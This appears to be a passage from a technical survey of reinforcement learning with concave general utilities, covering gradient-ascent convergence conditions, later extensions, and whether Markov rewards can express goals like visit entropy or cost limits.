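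Ordinary reward is a special case, with M = 2γA/(1−γ)³ for A actions. The bound then implies that gradient ascent needs at most on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁵ε) steps, times the same squared ratio, to come within ε of the best value. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues gave a bound of order SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²) for the same algorithm. The new bound is smaller by a factor of order 1/((1−γ)ε), or about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The improvement comes entirely from using hidden convexity in the analysis.

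The bound is very loose, however. Suppose state 2 of the example gives a reward of 1 per visit. Then M = 16, the best policy has visit shares of (0.4, 0.6), the largest ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the bound is 23,040/(k+1). The best policy has a return of 1.2 and the worst has 0.2, so no policy is more than 1.0 below the best, and the bound is uninformative for the first 23,000 steps. Exact ascent with the prescribed step size of 1/16 goes from the worst policy to the best in fewer than 100 steps.

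### Checking the conditions

Someone who wants to rely on these results has to check four things:

- The utility is concave in λ and, for the rates, smooth.
- Ascent follows exact gradients rather than estimates from samples.
- Every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.
- Parameters and occupancy measures correspond one to one, and the average of two occupancy measures from the policy class also belongs to the class.

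For tabular policies, Zhang and colleagues show that the third condition implies the fourth. Without the third condition, gradient ascent can get stuck even with an ordinary reward. This happens in a version of the two-state example where the agent always starts in state 1. Staying in state 1 pays 1, staying in state 2 pays 3, and switching pays nothing. An agent that always goes to state 1 earns 2 in total. Leaving state 1 would earn it only 0.5, because it would come straight back. Changing what it does in state 2 has no effect, because it never gets there. The policy is therefore stationary, although moving to state 2 and staying there would earn 3. If the agent sometimes started in state 2, gradient ascent would make it more likely to stay there, and could escape the stationary policy.

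The fourth condition is a problem for any policy class that leaves out some policies. One example is the one-parameter class that goes to state 1 with the same probability p from both states. With the original starting probabilities and a reward of 1 for staying in either state, the expected total is 2p² − 1.4p + 1.2. Gradient ascent from p = 0.2 leads to p = 0, which gives 1.2, while p = 1 gives 1.8 and the unrestricted policy "always stay" gives 2. The condition isn't necessary, since the same one-parameter class has no bad stationary points for entropy. But without it, someone has to check for bad stationary points for each utility and environment.

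The first reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues praised the theorem but doubted that it had any meaningful examples beyond the tabular case. The reviewer also noted that the theorem excludes softmax policies, which are the usual choice in practice. Adding the same constant to all of a state's softmax parameters leaves the policy unchanged, so the parameters do not correspond one to one with λ. Probabilities of 0 and 1 require infinite parameters, and near those probabilities, changing the parameters hardly changes the policy. With two actions, the derivative of an action's probability p with respect to its parameter is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

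The July 2020 preprint did not discuss this. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues concede that their result "may not be valid for general softmax parametrization without additional regularization". They say that it holds for tabular softmax policies if the parameters of each state sum to zero and stay within a bounded region. That region must also be shaped so that the resulting occupancy measures form a convex set. Limiting the difference between any two parameters of the same state achieves this, because it limits the ratio of two action probabilities, which is a linear constraint on λ. However, it also prevents any action probability from reaching zero. If the limit keeps every probability at 0.01 or more, the best total for state 2 in the example falls from 1.2 to 1.19. This loss seems small, and the published version largely answers the reviewer's objection for tabular policies,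 though not for neural networks.

### The two ascent experiments

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on two tasks in Frozen Lake, the 16-square grid on which they had tested their gradient estimates. In the first, the agent maximised the entropy of its visit shares over 100,000 episodes. This entropy rose above that of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and the agent covered the grid much more evenly.

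In the second, the agent had to reach the goal while avoiding costly squares, using the log barrier with β = 1, 2 or 4 over 10,000 episodes. Ordinary reward maximisation (β = 0) served as the comparison. It earned the most reward and hit the most obstacles, while β = 4 earned the least and hit the fewest. (The supplement gives the penalty for a costly square as 0.4 in one place and 0.2 in another.)

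Neither experiment meets the theorem's conditions. Both used softmax policies with unrestricted parameters, every episode began on the same square, and the gradients were estimates. The log barrier is also undefined for policies that exceed the budget. The experiments are therefore evidence that ascent can work where the theorem does not apply, but they do not test the theorem. They are also weak evidence of global optimality, because the baseline, a random policy, is easy to beat. There are only 64 state-action pairs, so the researchers could have estimated the transition probabilities, solved the concave problem in λ directly, and reported how close ascent came to the true maximum.

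### What later work relaxes

Later work dropped the condition on exact gradients first. The variance-reduced method of 2021 reaches a near-optimal value from sampled episodes. It also replaces the one-to-one condition with a local version, in which parameters and occupancy measures need to correspond only near each θ, as long as a small move towards the best λ stays within that neighbourhood.

Other researchers have applied hidden convexity to new problems while keeping the remaining conditions. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) studies two players with opposed utilities of their visit frequencies. Each player's problem has hidden convexity when the other's policy is fixed, but simple gradient methods can still cycle, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Subtracting a small multiple of ‖λ‖² from one player's utility prevents this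 by making that utility strongly concave. If the players then alternate single updates, they reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain more than ε by changing policy alone, in on the order of ε⁻⁶ steps. The proof assumes tabular policies and a positive starting probability for every state. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players remember the last round, the amount a player could gain by deviating fell to a small positive value that depended on the size of the subtracted term.

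*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy against the worst utility in a given set, in case the training utility is wrong. Its main algorithm for concave problems approaches a stationary point at a rate of 1/√K after K steps, and it has a global guarantee only when the model is known and the state space is small enough to optimise λ directly. Hidden convexity suggests that these stationary points are global optima for tabular policies when every starting state is possible, because the worst case over a family of concave utilities is itself concave and the 2020 theorem would then apply.

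*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) handles hard constraints with a quadratic penalty of fixed weight instead of the log barrier. It also gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on violations that the algorithm adjusts during training. The method guarantees that the final policy is within ε of both the best reward and the constraint limits after on the order of ε⁻⁶ gradient evaluations. Earlier methods often guaranteed only that a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training would satisfy the constraints on average. The analysis of the inner loop adapts the 2020 proof and gives the same 1/k rate. Its bound also grows as the inverse square of the smallest starting probability, which is a factor of 10⁸ for a uniform start over 10,000 states.

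Lu and colleagues extend the guarantee beyond the tabular case to log-linear policies, which are softmax policies whose parameters weight a limited number of features. The extension holds only if the features can represent each update almost perfectly. The paper gives the permitted error as of order 1/ε¹⁶, which would hardly be a restriction. Since they require a "sufficiently small" error, they presumably mean ε¹⁶, which is 10⁻¹⁶ times a constant at ε = 0.1.

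*Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) addresses large state spaces. Its algorithm uses maximum likelihood to fit a parametric distribution, such as a neural network, to the states the agent visits, and computes the pseudo-reward from that distribution. The linear-feature method of 2023 minimised squared error instead, which can be tiny even for a bad estimate when there are many states. For example, suppose the true distribution is uniform over 10,000 states, and the estimate doubles the probability of half of them and gives the rest zero. The mean squared error is only 10⁻⁸.

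When λ is estimated by maximum likelihood, the number of samples needed depends on the number of parameters, m, in the fitted distribution, not on the number of states. Barakat and colleagues prove that about m/ε⁴ samples are enough to get within ε of the maximum of a concave utility, assuming that the fitted family contains the true distribution and that the algorithm finds the best fit. In tests on learning from demonstrations, counting visits worked fairly well with 100 states but fell well behind maximum likelihood with 1,000 and 10,000.

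The global guarantee still rests on the local one-to-one condition, which the paper calls a strong assumption. It states the condition for softmax policies with unbounded parameters, and requires one constant to limit how far the parameters move for a given change in λ. An ordinary tabular softmax policy cannot meet that requirement, because the movement needed grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. The paper does remove the dependence on the number of states in estimating λ. For the neural-network policies that large problems call for, its result without the one-to-one condition is convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

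## Whether a reward function could express the same goal

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising an expected cumulative reward. If so, a person who wants an agent to spread its visits evenly needs no general utility, only the right reward. Whether such a reward exists depends on what it has to do:

- It could have the same best policies as the utility.
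- It could rank all policies in the same order, which is more demanding.
- If no fixed reward does either, an algorithm that can only maximise rewards might still solve the problem when the reward changes during training.

"Reward" here means a Markov reward, a fixed number attached to each state and action, unless the text says otherwise.

### The same best policies

In the two-state example, maximising the pseudo-reward at the optimum is not equivalent to maximising entropy. This pseudo-reward is the same in both states, so every policy earns the same total. "Always go to 1" therefore maximises it, even though its entropy is only 0.325.

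No other reward expresses the goal better. If a policy maximises a fixed reward and takes both actions in some state, the two actions must be equally good there, or the agent would get more reward by always taking the better one. The highest-entropy policy, p₁ = p₂ = 0.2, goes to state 1 with probability 0.2 from either state and takes both actions in both states. Any reward that makes this policy optimal therefore makes every policy optimal.

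Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that, for some environments and concave utilities, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies. This is because the utility can require a randomised policy, and no fixed reward ever requires one. The log barrier can fail in the same way as entropy, since its pseudo-reward at the best policy in the earlier example is zero everywhere.

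Some concave utilities have an equivalent reward in this sense. For example, if a demonstrator always goes to state 1, the imitation utility has the same single best policy as a reward of 1 per visit to state 1.

### A reward that changes between rounds

The title of the paper by Zahavy and colleagues refers to algorithms. They show that any method for maximising rewards can solve a concave problem if a second player keeps changing the reward. By the duality formula, F(λ) is the minimum over z of

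G(λ, z) = ⟨λ, z⟩ − F*(z)

Maximising F is therefore a game between a policy player, who chooses λ to make G large, and a reward player, who chooses z to make G small. For any fixed z, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

A player's average regret over K rounds is how much better it could have done per round with the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose this is at most ε for the policy player and δ for the reward player, and let λ̄ be the average of the occupancy measures λₖ from all rounds. Then

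F(λ̄) = min_z averageₖ G(λₖ, z) ≥ averageₖ G(λₖ, zₖ) − δ ≥ max_λ averageₖ G(λ, zₖ) − ε − δ ≥ max_λ F(λ) − ε − δ

The last step holds because G(λ, z) is at least F(λ) for every z. When the rewards are bounded, standard algorithms have regret of order 1/√K, so the average is within O(1/√K) of the best value.

The simplest version is the Frank–Wolfe method from convex optimisation, which Hazan and colleagues had used for entropy: the policy player fully maximises the gradient of the utility at the average of all past visits. In the two-state example, suppose the agent begins with "always go to 2". The reward then always favours whichever state has had less than half of the visits so far:

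| Round | Policy | State 1's share this round | State 1's average share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always go to 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | always go to 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 3 | always go to 2 | 0.4 | 0.567 |
| 4 | always go to 2 | 0.4 | 0.525 |
| 5 | always go to 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

After round 5 the two states have equal rewards, so every policy is a best response. If the agent breaks ties by choosing "always go to 2", the sequence repeats, and the average after K rounds is always within 0.3/K of 0.5.

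The policies never converge, and none of them is optimal. To use the result, the agent can either pick one of the five at random at the start of each run or convert the average occupancy measure into a stationary policy. Here, that policy goes to state 1 with probability 0.36 from state 1 and 0.04 from state 2. The two probabilities add up to 0.4, as they do for every stationary policy with the highest entropy.

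Zahavy and colleagues point out that the method of Zhang and colleagues solves a new saddle-point problem for every gradient step, and that its convergence guarantee assumes exact solutions. The game solves one saddle-point problem over all the rounds. Much of this objection no longer applies with the later plug-in estimator, and gradient ascent has the advantage of ending with a single policy.

The policy player doesn't have to solve its problem fully in each round. If it makes just one update per round using UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by assuming the best about uncertain transitions, the number of samples needed falls from about 1/ε³ to 1/ε². Both figures assume that the reward player has the agent's true visit frequencies, but in practice it must estimate them.

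### The same ranking of all policies

Training often stops before it reaches the best policy, so *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares objectives by how they rank all policies. A reward that ranks them correctly is more likely to give a useful signal during training.

An agent could flip a weighted coin at the start of each run, then follow "always go to 1" for the whole run with probability 1/5 and "always go to 2" with probability 4/5. State 1's share is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the entropy is 0.693. Each policy alone gives a lower entropy, 0.325 for the first and 0.673 for the second.

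No fixed reward can rank the coin flip above both of its parts, because the flip's expected reward is 1/5 of one part's plus 4/5 of the other's, which lies between the two. The same is true even if the reward depends on the full sequence of states and actions in a run.

A fixed reward can sometimes rank deterministic policies in the same order as entropy. The entropies are 0.673 for both "always go to 2" and "always switch", 0.500 for "always stay" and 0.325 for "always go to 1". If the reward is 1 for leaving state 1, 1/3 for staying in state 2 and 0 otherwise, the policies' returns are 1.2, 1.2, 0.133 and 0, which matches the entropy order. But the stochastic policy p₁ = p₂ = 0.2 has a return of only 1.067, although its entropy is the highest possible.

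Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied deterministic policies of this kind. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, and proved that some tasks of each type have no Markov reward. For example, suppose the agent must take the same action in both states, so that "always go to 1" and "always go to 2" are acceptable. A reward that makes both optimal must make the two actions equally good in each state, so "always stay" and "always switch" are optimal too. A concave utility can express this task, such as minus the squared distance from λ to the line segment between the two acceptable occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of the other two policies are not on that segment, because each is a separate corner of the polytope.

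Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method that uses a linear program to find a suitable reward for a known finite environment or establish that none exists. They tested it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in environments with a few states and actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

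### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. Four of their conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to characterise the maximisation of expected utility:

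- Completeness: for any two distributions, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers "A with probability w, otherwise C" to "B with probability w, otherwise C".
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the history. If u is the utility of a history, the reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes u. A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor, and therefore the discount, may depend on the step.

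The goal "take the same action in both states" violates the fifth axiom. Going to state 1 from state 2 is right if the agent earlier went to state 1 from state 1, and wrong if it went to state 2, so the agent's earlier choice reverses which action is preferred in state 2.

The entropy of average visits is a continuous numerical score, so it satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, but it violates independence. Let A and C both be "always go to 2", let B be "always go to 1", and let w be 1/5. Entropy ranks A above B, but mixing each with C reverses the ranking, because A mixed with C is still A, with entropy 0.673, while B mixed with C is the coin flip, with entropy 0.693.

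A limit on expected cost violates independence too, as Bowling and colleagues show with an example of four histories. In the two-state example, suppose each visit to state 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 1.5. "Always switch" has an expected cost of 1.2 and is preferred to "always go to 1", which exceeds the limit at 1.8. If each is mixed half and half with "always go to 2", which has an expected cost of 0.8, the mixtures have expected costs of 1.0 and 1.3. Both are within the limit, and the one containing "always go to 1" is now preferred because its expected reward is higher.

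### Where general utilities stand among other objectives

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of stationary policies that each can express. One of these, "functions from occupancy measures to reals", is the class of general utilities. It can express every ranking that an expected score of trajectories can, and others. It is equivalent to an arbitrary function of the expected returns of several rewards, but this may require one reward for every possible transition, which means 400 rewards for 10 states and 4 actions.

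Concave utilities are a smaller class than general utilities. Subramani and colleagues show that general utilities can express some rankings that trajectory scores cannot, such as one that treats all policies above a threshold return as equally good and all those below it as equally bad. A concave utility cannot express this ranking either, because it cannot be flat and then jump upwards.

The coin flip falls outside their comparison because it is not a stationary policy. This makes no difference for fixed rewards, since the stationary policy with the same λ has the same expected return, but it matters for trajectory scores. In the two-state example, a score based on the starting state and first two actions can have the expectation −(p₁ + p₂ − 0.4)². The stationary policies that maximize this expectation are exactly those that maximize entropy. However, an agent with memory could score higher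 than these policies without spreading its visits evenly, and a different environment would need a different score.

Rewards that depend on memory can also express some goals that general utilities cannot. A reward machine, whose rewards depend on a finite record of the past, can distinguish policies that have the same λ, but every function of λ gives those policies the same value.

Subramani and colleagues draw a lesson for reward learning, in which a model infers the objective from human feedback. Many methods fit a reward to individual transitions and so assume that a Markov reward exists. Suppose people judge the coin flip to be better than both "always go to 1" and "always go to 2". No fixed reward fits these judgments, however many are collected. Asking people to compare single trajectories, another common approach, would not reveal the preference, because the preference concerns many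 runs taken together. Researchers have begun to develop reward learning for reward machines and a few other types of objective.

### Whether such preferences are rational

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that a preference that violates the axioms is not a sensible goal. Bowling and colleagues say their result presumes that goals can be "rationally expressed", and they treat the fact that people often behave irrationally as a separate matter. Subramani and colleagues likewise ask whether going beyond trajectory scores adds much if preferences ought to satisfy continuity and independence.

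The coin flip seems to support the defenders. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent then follows a policy that the person ranks below the coin flip, so it is hard to see what the person gained by flipping it.

This objection works if the outcome is a single run. But suppose an engineer is collecting data from 1,000 runs. The coin then splits the runs into about 200 of one kind and 800 of the other, and the combined data cover both states evenly. The engineer's preferences between whole datasets can satisfy independence, and they violate it only if each run counts as a separate outcome. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the use of expected, cumulative, discounted rewards as part of a goal's syntax and the assumption that goals are preferences over histories as part of its semantics, so the dispute about the coin flip is over the semantics.

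The defenders' argument is stronger when a cost limit is meant to protect a single machine. Mixing "always go to 1" with "always go to 2" keeps the average cost at 1.3, but half of the runs follow a policy whose expected cost is 1.8. The owner of one robot has good reason to reject this mixture, even though it satisfies the constraint.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the axioms more broadly in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that expressing a goal as a reward forces it to obey all five axioms, and that designers should ask whether this is appropriate. Completeness, for example, rules out values that cannot be compared, and some philosophers believe happiness and justice are such values. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that living things often have goals that violate independence. An organism has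 to keep its temperature and acidity within limits rather than maximise them, and the best policy under such constraints may be random, such as foraging with probability one half. This is evidence that the constrained form is common in nature, but, as with the robot, there is the question of whether the limits apply to averages or to each individual life.

An objective can also fail to satisfy the axioms by violating continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic objectives, in which one reward has absolute priority over another. Concave utilities that are continuous in λ do not include these objectives.

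### Average visits or each run

The coin flip does much worse if the objective is the average entropy of each run's own visits. In 32% of its runs, the agent never leaves its starting state, and the entropy is zero. In the other 68%, it leaves at once and never returns. The first step has half of the total discounted weight, so the shares are (0.5, 0.5) and the entropy is 0.693. The average is therefore 0.68 × 0.693 = 0.471.

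An agent that leaves its starting state and never returns scores the full 0.693. But it needs memory, because in state 1 it must leave if the run began there and stay if the run began in state 2. The best deterministic stationary policy, which always switches states, scores 0.637.

The per-run objective is an expected score of trajectories, so it satisfies independence and a history-based reward can express it. Mutti and colleagues construct such a reward by making the whole history part of the state and giving a reward at the end equal to the utility of the run's visits. The number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the run. Two original states and 20 steps already give about a million possible sequences.

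Pooling the data from n runs falls between these cases. The expected entropy of the coin flip's pooled visits is 0.601 for two runs and 0.677 for ten, and it approaches 0.693 as n grows. Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimising average visits when the utility is evaluated on only n runs. The bound applies to utilities that change by at most L times the change in the visit shares. With S states and T steps per run, it is of order LT√(S/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Entropy does not meet the condition, because its slope grows without limit as a visit share approaches zero.

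Their experiments in small environments compared the best policy for a single run with the best policy for state visits averaged over runs. The single-run policy did better on exploration, imitation and risk tasks. In exploration, it used memory to cover the states evenly in every run, while the other policy chose actions at random and sometimes covered the states unevenly.

They suggest that the difference fades when runs are infinitely long. With discounting it can remain, as in the two-state example, where runs never end but the early steps keep most of the weight. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies this setting. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) gives a practical method for a single run. It builds a larger decision process, the "occupancy MDP",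 and searches a tree of possible futures before each action. With enough search it provably finds the best action at each step, so the agent need not compute a policy for every possible history in advance.
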